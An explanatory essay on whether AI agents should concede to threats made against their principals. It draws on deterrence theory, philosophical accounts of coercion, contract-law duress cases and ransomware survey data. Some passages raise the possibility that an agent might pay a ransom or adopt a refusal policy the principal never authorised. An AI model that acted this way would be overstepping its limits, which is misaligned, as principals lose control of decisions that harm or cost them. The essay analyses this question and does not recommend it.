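# Whether an AI agent should yield to threats made against its principal

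## What it means to threaten an agent's principal

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built on a large language model, that acts with little supervision on behalf of a person or organization, called its principal. It might pay invoices, manage files, or negotiate purchases. People with money or secrets attract threats, and when a principal entrusts these to an agent, the agent may be the first to receive a demand and may be able to meet it. The agent must then decide whether to give in. Economists and strategists studied older forms of this problem during the Cold War, under the names of deterrence and coercion.

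Suppose a regional freight company has put an agent in charge of its servers and a payment account. Overnight, a criminal gang breaks in and runs ransomware, software that encrypts files so their owner cannot open them. By morning, nobody can read the dispatch records. The gang has left a note on every screen demanding cryptocurrency in exchange for a decryption key. The ransom is well below what weeks of idle trucks would cost.

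A furniture maker's purchasing agent is negotiating next year's supply of hinges. The supplier raises its price by 20%, calls the offer final, and says it will stop deliveries on Friday unless the agent accepts. The furniture maker could find hinges elsewhere, but not by Friday.

In the last case, a private individual lets an agent sort mail and move small amounts of money. A stranger sends a message with intimate photographs of the user attached, and threatens to send them to the user's employer and family unless the user pays by midnight. The agent receives the message while the user is asleep.

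The gang and the stranger are threateners, parties who say they will harm the principal unless the principal meets a demand, which is whatever they want paid or done. A threat is a conditional promise to make the principal worse off than if the threatener had stayed away, made to extract a concession. Whether the supplier fits this definition depends on the baseline, the outcome against which one measures the harm. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* observes that ordinary trade talks consist largely of offers with a possible walkout behind them. Credibility is how far the other side believes a party will carry out its threat or stick to its refusal. A refusal policy is a standing rule not to concede to threats, which writers on hostage-taking call a no-concessions policy.

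### The single case and the general rule

Once the freight company's files are encrypted, no policy it might have announced earlier will decrypt them. Act-level reasoning means choosing the response with the best consequences now that the threat has been made, and here it may well favor paying. Policy-level reasoning means choosing the general rule of response with the best consequences, including the rule's effect on which threats people make. A gang that expects the company to refuse has little reason to break in. Refusing as a rule could therefore cost less over the years than paying as a rule, even though the company would do better to break the rule whenever deterrence fails.

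Act-level reasoning need not be short-sighted. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when extortion is feasible, giving in to a demand for $10,000 may cost much more than $10,000, because a concession encourages others to try. A careful act-level reasoner counts this future consequence of the present act, but leaves out the threats that were never made because somebody judged in advance that this principal would not pay.

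If no outsider will ever hear about a threat and the threatener will never return, yielding cannot encourage future threats, so the argument from reputation does not apply. But the threatener may have chosen this principal by predicting how it would respond, and a principal that everyone expected to refuse would probably not have been threatened. Causal decision theory and functional decision theory, two rival accounts of rational choice, differ on whether this is a reason to refuse once the threat has been made.

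### Why the victim has to believe the threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) distinguished two things that people call threats. In the first, the threatener says it will do what it would want to do anyway, as when a shop says it will cut its price if a competitor does. In the second, the threatener promises to do something it would not want to do before or after the fact, such as ramming a car that will not yield or calling a costly strike over a few cents an hour. This second kind of threatener gains from making the threat but loses by carrying it out, because once the victim has refused, the threat has failed and punishing the victim brings the threatener only losses. A victim who sees this has reason to doubt the threat, and a threat the victim does not believe achieves nothing.

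A threatener can make a threat credible through commitment, which means arranging in advance for backing down to be impossible or worse than going ahead. Schelling writes that a threatener can stake a reputation on following through, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences. A driver who speeds up until stopping is impossible leaves the other driver with the "last clear chance" to prevent the crash, a phrase Schelling borrows from accident law. A threat can also succeed when the harm would not fall mainly on the victim, as when someone threatens to smash another person's old car with their own new one. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, likewise rejects the common view that a credible threat must hurt its target more than its maker. *Factors of extortion scenarios*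 does list harm that falls mainly on the target among the conditions under which extortion works well, but as a rule of thumb about when threats are likely to benefit the threatener, which leaves room for Schelling's exceptions.

The stranger with the photographs fits this analysis closely, because publishing them would leave the user with nothing to pay for and remove the user's main reason for keeping quiet. The columnist Tim Harford, in InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), credits the judge Richard Posner with the point that a blackmail victim who is not a criminal has a strong counterthreat, which is to go to the police, and has nothing to lose by going once the secret is out.

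The ransomware gang fits less well, because it did the damage before it asked for anything. If the freight company refuses to pay, the gang can carry out its threat by doing nothing, and it gives up nothing by doing so because it was not going to be paid anyway. Schelling described the general pattern long before ransomware existed. When a punishment starts early and grows with time, the threatener has already acted, and the victim has the last chance to stop the harm. The freight company therefore has little reason to expect the gang to back down because punishing it would be expensive.

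A victim gains by paying only if payment averts the harm, so the victim must also believe that it will. Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that coercion therefore needs an assurance, perhaps an unspoken one, alongside the threat. The freight company might ask for a few decrypted files as proof that the key works, but the user cannot check that a stranger has deleted every copy of a photograph.

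Threateners also have trouble building a record of following through. Someone who keeps promises gives others a reason to trust the next one, but *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'* explains that successful threats don't provide such evidence, because nobody sees whether the threatener would have carried them out. A threatener who wants a reputation for ruthlessness can therefore gain something from a victim who refuses, and may punish that victim at a loss to itself so that others will see it.

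Potential victims can make commitments of their own. They can share the risk with others in advance, as insurance does, or appear too stubborn to be worth threatening. They can also make themselves unreachable, since a kidnapper who cannot contact the family cannot collect a ransom. Schelling notes that some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver has no control over the alarm and lock. These measures must be in place and visible before the threatener commits. If the victim becomes stubborn only when the demand arrives, it is too late to deter the threat, and both sides may stand firm and lose. An agent's refusal policy therefore cannot prevent a threat if nobody outside knows about it, but the principal still suffers the consequences each time the agent follows it.

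### Blackmail as a gamble

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist and military analyst, set out the victim's side of the problem in a lecture in March 1959. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) uses "blackmail" to mean coercion in general and reduces it to a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts the result or punishes. The four combinations have the following outcomes for the user with the photographs.

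| | The stranger accepts the result | The stranger punishes |
|---|---|---|
| **The user resists** | The user loses nothing | The photographs go out, and the stranger has taken a risk for no money |
| **The user complies** | The user loses the money | The user loses the money and the photographs go out anyway |

If we ignore the bottom right-hand cell, complying brings a certain, moderate loss, while resisting brings either no loss or a much larger one. The victim's best choice depends on how likely punishment is. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), drawn from the same series of lectures, uses the term "critical risk" for the probability at which a decision-maker is indifferent between two options. The paper deals with the risk of an enemy's nuclear first strike, but the idea applies fairly easily to extortion.

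A threat need not be very credible to work if the demand is small compared with the harm, so a threatener whom few people believe can compensate by asking for less. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to herself of $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Assume that paying would settle the matter and that Bob cares only about how much money he keeps on average. Bob's critical risk is one in ten, because a certain loss of $1,000 is as bad as a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000. Bob may well doubt that Alice would spend $500 for nothing, but if he thinks there is a 15 percent chance that she would, he does better, in this one encounter, to pay.

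The threatener's task is to push the victim's estimate above the critical risk. Ellsberg names four main techniques:

- binding oneself irrevocably, as a gang might with a program that deletes the key at a set hour
- putting up a forfeit, something of value that the threatener loses by backing down
- making the victim unsure of what would be rational
- appearing irrational, or actually being so, for which the example is Hitler

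The victim does not know the true probability, however. Ellsberg concluded that logic alone cannot determine how to blackmail successfully, because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, and he called successful blackmail an art. Zappia (2015), in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*, connects the lecture with Ellsberg's better-known work on choices where the odds are unknown. Many people would rather bet on a draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from an urn with 100 balls in an unknown mixture, even if they do not care which color they bet on in either urn. A company that has never heard of the gang threatening it also faces unknown odds. It might pay more than the expected loss would justify to avoid them, and forget that it does not know how likely the gang is to keep its word either.

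### What changes when software decides

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) starts from a case in which Bob has handed some decisions to an AI agent. Alice announces that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. The agent can concede the market or refuse. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she has wasted her money and Bob is worse off. This is the same game that Ellsberg described, except that the agent now decides how to respond to a threat that would harm Bob.

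Human employees have long been in that position. In December 1958 an elderly woman put a glass of colorless liquid on a bank counter and passed the teller a note saying it was acid and she would throw it unless the teller filled a bag with cash. As Harford tells the story in InvestSMART's column, a cool-headed teller might have reasoned that throwing the acid could bring the woman only a longer prison sentence. The teller handed over the bank's money. When the police caught the woman at a later robbery, the glass held tap water. Banks responded with locks, alarms and other controls that their staff could not override.

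A software agent is even further removed from the harm. It loses no money when it pays, and nobody releases photographs of it when it refuses. Fear will not push it to concede, as it may have pushed the teller, but the prospect of ruin will not stop it from refusing rashly either. Its response depends on its training, instructions and permissions. That makes software a promising way to commit to a response in advance, much like the truck's lock, but for the same reason it is dangerous if the person who set it up misjudged the situation.

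An agent can answer in seconds at any hour, so the user loses the old defense of being out of reach. Schelling points out that after a threat has failed but before the threatener acts on it, both sides have an interest in undoing the threatener's commitment to carry it out. If the agent sends an instant, final refusal while the user sleeps, it could end that interval before anyone has called the police.

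One model may serve very many principals, and if it responds to threats in much the same way for all of them, its habits amount to a policy, whether or not anyone chose one. The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers a single target who faces many possible extorters, and finds that the target has reason to resist even when resisting does it great harm, because giving in could encourage the others. A widely used model is in some ways such a target, since a threatener who learns that it concedes for one user can try the same message on others. A threatener might even rent access to the model and rehearse. But a predictable model need not favor the threatener. In the extreme case where each side can predict the other perfectly, *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no obvious solution. The threatener may foresee a refusal and make no threat, or may commit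 first, so that the target foresees the punishment and gives in.

The comparison with a single target fails because a refusal can harm one person while mostly benefiting others. A government that refuses to bargain with hijackers can hope to benefit by deterring future hijackings. If a model refuses on behalf of the user with the photographs, that user suffers the harm, while most of the deterrence may benefit other users. It may also be unclear whether the agent has the authority to make that choice. The furniture maker was thinking of hinges when it set its agent's spending limit. The freight company's agent is technically able to pay a ransom from the payment account, but perhaps nobody ever considered whether it should.

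Anyone who designs or judges such an agent must therefore ask which response serves the principal, both in the case at hand and as a general rule, and who may choose a response that could hurt this principal. These questions are separate, because a refusal policy might save the freight company money on average even if the agent had no right to adopt it without the company's consent.

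## Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A refusal policy helps only if the agent applies it to threats and not to hard bargains. The furniture maker would lose its hinges and, before long, its suppliers if its agent turned down every tough offer. But an agent that treated extortion as ordinary trade would haggle with the ransomware gang over the price of the key and pay whenever the price was lower than the cost of idle trucks, which would give other gangs a reason to try.

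Payoffs alone do not distinguish a threat from a hard bargain. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. In both, two parties divide what they gain by avoiding a worse outcome. The gang and the freight company both do better if they agree on a ransom than if the company refuses and the files stay locked, just as the supplier and the furniture maker both do better if they agree on a price than if they part without a deal.

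A threat and a hard bargain differ in what a concession leads other people to do. Paying a ransom attracts more gangs, whereas paying well for hinges may attract more suppliers. A reputation for refusing helps the freight company by keeping gangs away, but it hurts the furniture maker by keeping away suppliers it could buy hinges from. The contrast is not perfect, since a supplier who learns that the furniture maker accepts any price described as final will ask for more next year.

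### Worse off than what?

The philosopher Robert Nozick began the modern debate about coercion with an article in 1969. His account classifies a proposal by comparing the outcome that the recipient likes less with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the comparison with a robber and a travel salesman. The robber will hurt a passerby unless she hands over her valuables. People who keep their valuables do not normally get hurt, so the robber is making a threat. The salesman will provide a vacation only if the customer pays. People do not normally get free vacations, so the salesman is making an offer. A proposal that combines a reward for agreeing with harm for refusing counts as a threat, because the test uses only the worse outcome.

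The test is harder to apply when it is unclear what is normal. In Nozick's best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer when compared with what usually happens, but a threat when compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would surely prefer the one without beatings, which makes the proposal a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should count only when the baselines disagree. But if they always counted, a customer who would like free electricity could call the power company's bill a threat, and an agent that measured every message against its principal's wishes would mistake many ordinary messages for extortion.

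Past treatment is not a reliable baseline either. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) reports the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making a worse offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline" instead. One natural way to apply it is to ask how the principal would have fared if the other party had stayed away. Nobody would have beaten the slave, and the merchant's customers would have shopped elsewhere, so this baseline classifies both cases correctly.

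Imagining the other party absent works less well when the parties have dealt with each other for years. If the hinge supplier vanished this morning, the furniture maker would have no hinges on Friday, but it would have found another supplier long ago if this one had never existed. The agent must therefore decide from what date to imagine the other party absent. In an example from David Zimmerman, an employer offers starvation wages to a destitute person on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat. The wages are better than destitution, but worse than what the person could have earned by leaving. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because he compares it with the person's situation without the employer's interference. This suggests that the agent should go back to the point before the other party began to close off the principal's alternatives.

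By the time a demand arrives, the baseline outcome is usually no longer available. The freight company, for example, can no longer keep the gang out of its servers. The agent therefore can't infer the baseline from the options still open and has to reconstruct it from contracts, logs and earlier messages.

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. The threat is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. Suppose a timber merchant says it will sue the furniture maker over an unpaid invoice. The lawsuit would leave the furniture maker worse off, but this isn't a threat in Wertheimer's sense because the furniture maker has no right to keep the timber without paying for it. An agent that checked only whether a proposal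 was harmful might apply its refusal policy to creditors and tax offices.

An agent can use both baselines, the first to detect a proposed harm and the second to filter out legitimate claims. It can ignore Wertheimer's condition that the victim has no reasonable choice, because that condition helps decide whether to excuse someone who gave in. A gang that encrypts a company's server for ransom has made a threat even if the company has a perfect backup. Nozick's definition of coercion is also of limited use here, because it requires the victim to comply, and the agent must classify the message before answering it.

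### Warnings, lawful threats and withheld benefits

A message can predict harm without threatening it. If the supplier writes that a strike at the steel mill will stop production on Friday, it is warning the furniture maker of something that will happen whether or not the furniture maker accepts a price. If the supplier writes that it will stop the trucks itself, it controls the harm and has tied it to a demand. The difference also matters morally. Anderson argues in *On the Immorality of Threatening* that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrongful than a deliberately false warning about harm from another source, and wrongful in a different way.

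It also helps to use Schelling's distinction between what a party would want to do anyway and what it would do only to back up a demand. A supplier has an obvious interest in ending sales that lose money, but the stranger has no obvious interest in mailing the photographs.

Tone is a poor guide to whether a message is a threat or a hard bargain. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) simulated 1,080 negotiations over road space between two language-model agents, one representing automated cars and the other representing cars with human drivers. On every turn, each agent wrote a private note and a public message. A model labeled the attitude of each note and message, with "push" and "threat" as separate categories. The private and public labels matched in only 44.5% of turns, although the private and public bids were often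 identical. The labels are uncertain because a model assigned them, but the result gives an agent some reason to read what a message proposes before reacting to how forceful it sounds.

Threats to do something lawful are harder to classify. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) discusses a pair of cases by the philosopher Tom Dougherty. A customer tells the owner of a struggling nightclub that unless he is let into the VIP area, he will stop coming (in the first case) or spread false rumors (in the second). Either would cost the club $1,000, so the owner is under the same pressure in both. Kiener and Patterson agree with Dougherty that the owner's consent is valid in the first case and invalid in the second. The verdicts differ because customers may take their business elsewhere but may not slander the owner, so the size of the loss cannot determine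 whether consent is valid.

But blackmailers often threaten things they have a right to do. In *Shasta Water Co. v. Croke* (1954), a creditor threatened to start a criminal prosecution over an unrelated matter unless the debtor paid. The court held that the resulting agreement was void even if the debtor owed the money. In the English case *Al Nehayan v Kent* (2018), the court treated a threat as a sign of blackmail if the person had no reasonable grounds for the demand, or if reasonable and honest people would not consider the threat a proper way to press it. As Kiener and Patterson observe, this test depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". The agent can still use it to check whether the threatened act is connected to the demand. Taking one's custom elsewhere is connected to how the club treats its customers, while a prosecution over something else has no bearing on whether a debt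 is due. *Real Assent*, a chapter on American contract law, lists threats to disclose embarrassing private details among those that courts consider improper, which covers the stranger with the photographs.

Judges have been reluctant to extend this reasoning to business. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the judges agreed that lawful pressure will rarely amount to duress in commercial bargaining, where the law generally accepts that each side pursues its own interest. Lord Hodge found two situations where English courts had granted relief. In one, somebody exploits knowledge of a crime by the victim or a close relative. In the other, somebody facing a legal claim uses illegitimate means to put the claimant in a weak position, then makes the claimant give up the claim.

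His example of the second situation was the *Cenk K*, a ship whose owners broke their contract to carry a cargo of scrap metal but promised the charterers a substitute ship and full compensation. The charterers relied on this and did not look for another ship. When time was short, the owners told them to take the substitute at a modest discount and waive all their claims, or leave it. The arbitrators found duress, and a judge upheld their decision. The final offer looked like many others in commerce, but the broken contract and misleading promises that came before it made it improper.

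Someone who withholds a benefit until their terms are met is usually making an offer rather than a threat. In *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, the owner of a first edition of *On Liberty* demands an exorbitant price from a buyer who desperately wants it. The buyer is no worse off than before, so most people would not call this coercion. It is harder to say the same of a rescuer who demands a fortune to pull a drowning person out of the water. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* concedes that, under Wertheimer's test, this is not a threat either if the drowning person has no right to the rescue.

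Kiener and Patterson describe a manufacturer that will miss the deadline on a government contract unless it replaces a failed machine part. Its regular supplier has one in stock but demands five times the usual price. They regard this as a clear case of coercion, although the supplier did not break the machine and the manufacturer would have been in trouble without the supplier. They may be right that the manufacturer should be able to get out of the purchase contract later. But refusing the demand will not make parts less likely to fail, so an agent deciding how to respond has more reason to treat it as a very hard bargain, compare the price with the cost of missing the deadline, and keep a record for any later legal challenge.

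The situation is different if the supplier already owes the part. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), a supplier threatened to stop deliveries its customer needed for a government contract unless the customer accepted higher prices, and New York's highest court found economic duress.

### The supplier's final price

Suppose the furniture maker's hinge contract ends on Friday and nobody has promised anything for next year, so the supplier is free to stop deliveries then. A year's supply is worth $120,000 to the furniture maker, and the supplier's final price is $105,000. If the furniture maker walked away and bought elsewhere, late and at greater expense, it would still gain $10,000.

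Accepting yields $120,000 − $105,000 = $15,000, which is $5,000 better than walking away. Refusing would leave the furniture maker no worse off than it would be without the supplier, so this is an ultimatum without a threat. An agent that uses act-level reasoning would accept. But a supplier who knows the agent reasons this way can ask for up to $110,000, the price at which accepting and walking away are equally good, and keep nearly all the benefit of the deal.

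The principal could instead give its agent a rule to refuse any price above $100,000. If the supplier gives way and sells at $100,000, the furniture maker gains $20,000. If the supplier does not give way, the furniture maker gains $10,000. Let p be the chance that the supplier gives way. The rule does better than accepting $105,000 when

20,000p + 10,000(1 − p) > 15,000,

that is, when p is greater than one half. The required chance depends heavily on the price that the supplier would otherwise get.

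| Final price | Gain from accepting | Chance of the supplier giving way above which the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| $102,000 | $18,000 | 80% |
| $105,000 | $15,000 | 50% |
| $108,000 | $12,000 | 20% |
| $110,000 | $10,000 | any chance at all |

A strict limit therefore works poorly against a price just above it, since the agent would be risking $8,000 to save $2,000. It also does nothing against a supplier that cannot afford to go lower. If a year's hinges cost the supplier $103,000 to make, holding firm won't bring the price down to $100,000, and the limit loses the furniture maker $5,000.

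Economists have found with the ultimatum game that people often refuse offers that would leave them better off. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. Rejections were less common when the sum or the offered share was larger. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, another survey of these experiments, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. It also notes that proposers may be generous because they fear rejection, not because they want to be fair.

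If fear of rejection explains even part of that generosity, the responders' readiness to walk away earns them better offers, and a price limit might do the same for the furniture maker. An agent that accepts every profitable offer gives up this advantage. But the players in these experiments know how much money they are dividing, and the agent usually does not. Suppose the furniture maker would pay up to $110,000 and the supplier asks for $105,000. If the supplier would sell for as little as $90,000, there is $20,000 to divide, and the furniture maker gets a quarter of it. If the supplier's lowest price is $103,000, there is only $7,000 to divide, and the furniture maker gets more than two thirds. An agent that copied the human dislike of stingy offers could easily reject a generous one, because it usually can't tell these cases apart.

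### A checklist and a hard case

An agent could put the following questions to any demand that comes with a consequence for refusing.

1. Who controls the harm? If it will happen whatever the principal answers, the message is a warning, and the agent should check whether it is true.
2. Would the harm hurt the principal at all? Oesterheld and colleagues include pointless threats among their tests for good reason.
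3. If the principal refuses, will it be worse off than if the sender had stayed away? If not, the message is an offer, and the agent can compare it with the alternatives.
4. Does the principal owe what the sender wants? A creditor or a regulator may be making a legitimate claim, however unwelcome.
5. Would the sender have any interest in doing the harmful thing if it could not use it to extract a concession?
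6. If the threatened act is lawful, what does it have to do with the demand?
7. Did the sender help to create the weakness that it is now exploiting?

Threateners will learn to phrase their demands as consulting fees or finder's fees, so the agent should judge a demand by the facts and not by how the sender describes it. If the evidence conflicts, the agent should tell its principal that instead of forcing the demand into one category.

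In a variant of the hinge case, the furniture maker has already signed a contract for next year's supply at $87,500, and the contract lets the supplier pass on increases in the cost of steel. Four days before the first delivery, the supplier writes that steel has gone up, that the price is now $105,000, and that it will ship no hinges until the furniture maker agrees. The agent asks for the steel invoices, which show an increase of $5,000.

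This is more than a warning because the supplier controls the trucks, although it cannot control the price of steel. The supplier would have a genuine interest in withholding the hinges if the contract price no longer covered its costs. The agent cannot tell whether the price still covers them, or whether the supplier waited until the last moment on purpose. It can more easily establish that the furniture maker owes $92,500 ($87,500 plus $5,000). At that price, the furniture maker would gain $27,500. Accepting the demand would reduce the gain to $15,000, and refusing would reduce it to $10,000, before any compensation the furniture maker might win in court.

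The two options are worth the same as when the supplier was free to walk away, but the baseline has risen from $10,000 to $27,500, so both now fall below it. Kiener and Patterson borrow two measures from the philosopher Joel Feinberg that show this change. Coercive pressure is the cost of refusing minus the cost of complying, here $17,500 − $12,500 = $5,000. Coercive burden is the sum of the two costs, here $30,000. The pressure is mild enough that refusing would be reasonable, but the supplier has left the furniture maker with no option that honors the contract.

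The agent should therefore treat $5,000 of the increase as a legitimate claim and the other $12,500 as a concession the supplier is trying to extract by threatening to break its contract. If the supplier later produces invoices for the full $17,500, the whole increase becomes a legitimate claim, regardless of how rudely the supplier announced it.

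## Working out whether to pay in a single case

Suppose the freight company's agent has concluded that the ransom note is a threat and that paying would be lawful. The gang wants $200,000. Losing the dispatch records for good would cost the company $1,000,000 in idle trucks and lost contracts. The agent puts the chance of that loss at 80% if the company refuses, since the backups are old and may not work, and at 30% if it pays, since the gang's key may not work either. The figures are illustrative, but anyone comparing paying with refusing needs an estimate of all four.

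Write D for the demand, L for the loss if the harm occurs, q for the chance of harm after a refusal, and r for the chance of harm despite payment. The expected costs are

paying: D + rL = $200,000 + 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

refusing: qL = 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000.

Paying is better when D + rL is less than qL, which rearranges to

D < (q − r)L.

The right-hand side is the most that it is worth paying. Here it comes to $500,000, so act-level reasoning pays the $200,000.

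The formula depends on the gap between q and r because paying lowers the chance of harm without eliminating it. In Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), Ray Umerley, the security chief of the incident-response firm Coveware, tells company boards to ask nearly the same question: "Does payment meaningfully change the probability, timing, or severity of future harm". An unreliable gang raises what Ellsberg calls the critical risk, the chance of harm after a refusal above which the company should pay. If payment always worked, the critical risk would be D/L, or 20%. Since payment fails 30% of the time, it is 50%.

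Now suppose the gang locked nothing but copied the company's contracts and its drivers' personal records, and wants $200,000 not to publish them, which is known as data-theft extortion. The gang might not publish if the company refuses, and even after paying, the company could never be sure the gang had deleted its copies, so q = 0.6 and r = 0.5 may be more realistic.

| | Locked files | Data-theft extortion |
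|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm after refusal (q) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of harm despite payment (r) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected cost of paying | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| Expected cost of refusing | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Most worth paying | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The demand and the possible loss are the same as before, but act-level reasoning now favors refusing. Paying would also be poor insurance for a nervous principal, because the worst outcome in both columns is to pay and suffer the harm anyway. That costs $1,200,000, while a company that refuses can lose at most $1,000,000.

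### When payment brings more demands

A gang that has received money once may come back. Let F be the expected cost of the later demands on the same principal that payment causes. Paying is then better only when

D + rL + F < qL.

In the running example, F must exceed $300,000 to reverse the answer.

A payment today may cause these demands, so causal decision theory counts F in full and does not always favor paying. Like all act-level reasoning, the formula leaves out deterred threats. It also leaves out harm to other companies that the gang can attack with the ransom money, unless the principal cares about those companies.

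Suppose that no gang returns to a company that refuses, but that each payment has a probability g of leading to another attack with the same costs. A company that pays every time then expects to lose $500,000 / (1 − g) in total. Refusing at the outset costs $800,000, so it is cheaper if g is above 37.5%.

The evidence on repeat extortion comes mostly from companies that sell protection against it. Some survey victims, who answer from memory. Incident-response firms report their own cases, and Veeam, which owns Coveware, says Coveware's cases are not a representative sample. A victim who hires a negotiator probably differs from one who quietly restores a backup. Different firms' caseloads can also show opposite trends. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* cites figures from the consultancy S-RM in which the share of victims who paid rose in 2025, while Coveware reports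 a long decline.

Proofpoint (2026), an email security company, surveyed 953 security professionals in 12 countries and found that 37% of the organizations that paid a ransom faced a second demand. That is almost exactly the break-even figure, but it is not an estimate of g, because a second demand over the same files may cost much less than a fresh attack, and some of these organizations would have faced another demand even if they had not paid.

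Larger numbers have the same defect. In CrowdStrike's *State of Ransomware Survey* (2025), 83% of organizations that had paid were attacked again, and an earlier edition of Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* found that 69% of payers suffered more than one attack. But in Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, 69% of all respondents, whether or not they had paid, were targeted several times within a year. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the match between the two 69% figures is partly luck. Still, if most organizations face repeated attacks, a high rate among payers does not prove that payment attracted the attacks.

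Estimating F requires comparing payers with refusers, which few surveys allow. ITPro's *Nearly one-third of ransomware victims are hit multiple times* gives enough figures from a Barracuda Networks survey for a rough estimate. In the survey, 31% of victims were attacked more than once. Victims paid the ransom in 32% of all cases and in 37% of cases where the victim was attacked more than once. If we treat these payment rates as shares of victims, about 36% of payers were attacked more than once, compared with about 29% of non-payers.

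If an attack costs $500,000, that difference of 7 percentage points makes F about $35,000, far less than $300,000. Even this may be too high, because poor defenses make a second attack more likely and also leave a victim with little choice but to pay, and a victim of two attacks has had two occasions to pay. It may also be too low, because the survey covered only 12 months and a gang may wait longer than that. An agent has some reason to add a modest F in a typical case, and a large one if it has specific grounds, such as a way into the servers that nobody has found and closed.

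The agent must also avoid counting the same loss twice. If the gang returns with a demand over the same files, a second payment belongs in F, while the loss from eventual publication belongs in r. Some later demands belong in neither, because the freight company would have received them even if it had refused to pay. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (2026) describes a group called Ransom Busters, which writes to past victims and offers to delete their stolen data from the attackers' servers for $20,000 to $60,000. Researchers think this is probably a second round of extortion by people connected with the original attacks. If the group writes to every past victim, its offer is a demand of this kind.

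### Keys that work and promises that may not

The company can test a decryption key. According to Computer Weekly's *Streisand effect*, criminals working with the LockBit ransomware group typically offered to decrypt two files for free, and a victim that has paid can try the key on the rest. But two files are a small sample. According to The Record, officials have warned that sloppy coding can make a key useless, and 41% of payers in Barracuda's survey did not recover all their data.

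Surveys disagree widely about how well payment works, partly because they measure different things. TechRadar's *Bad news — paying a ransomware demand might cause hackers to come back* adds to Proofpoint's results, reporting that 56% of payers regained access after a single payment and that only 2% paid and never regained it. But the earlier Veeam edition cites figures showing that only 10% of payers recovered more than 90% of their data, and most recovered less than half. Both could be true if many victims get a working key but find much of their data damaged.

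The formula uses the average share of the loss that remains after paying. If half of payers recover everything and the other half are left with a fifth of the loss, the agent should use an r of 0.1, not 0.5. If a company needs only this month's dispatch records to get its trucks moving, a key that recovers 60% of its files could be worth nearly the full price or almost nothing, depending on whether those records are among them. The agent therefore has good reason to choose the test files carefully.

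No test can show that a gang has deleted every copy of stolen data. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* recalls that many lawyers and incident responders used to recommend payment anyway because they believed LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. In February 2024, British investigators and their foreign partners took over LockBit's systems. The National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group* reported that some of the data on those systems belonged to victims who had paid.

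LockBit supplied its software to affiliates, criminals who carried out the break-ins. *Did LockBit really delete your data if you paid them* (2024) notes that even the affiliates did not know LockBit had kept the data. A negotiator may therefore have promised deletion in good faith, and an agent could not have detected the problem by judging the negotiator's sincerity.

However, the advisers had relied on the observation that data rarely appeared in public after a victim paid, and the seizure did not show that this was wrong, because a gang can keep data without publishing it. Veeam's 2026 report accepts that payment may reduce the risk of release in the short or medium term. The LockBit evidence therefore supports raising r, and raising it most for data that stay harmful for years. For the freight company, that means raising it more for the drivers' medical records than for the price list,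 which will be out of date by next summer.

Stolen data can also escape from a gang that intends to delete it. In June 2026 a group called Icarus broke into Klue, a market intelligence company, and took data belonging to Klue's customers. The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that Klue told its customers Icarus had said it was taking steps to delete the data. But a second group had obtained some of it, reportedly through a mistake by the Icarus operator, and demanded money from the customers directly. Icarus asked Klue to tell the customers not to pay. The case shows that a promise from one gang gives no protection against another. It may not be an example of a payment that failed, because nobody has confirmed the second group's allegation that Klue paid Icarus.

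The Silent Ransom Group steals data from law firms without encrypting anything. In early October 2026, an unidentified person published thousands of the group's internal messages. *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending 'agents' into US law firms* (Martin, 2026) counted about 50 organizations in the records and roughly $200 million in settlements claimed by the group. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) put the alleged total at $207 million from 27 law firms in six months. The gang itself reported these amounts, although the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis linked some of the cryptocurrency addresses to known extortions by the group.

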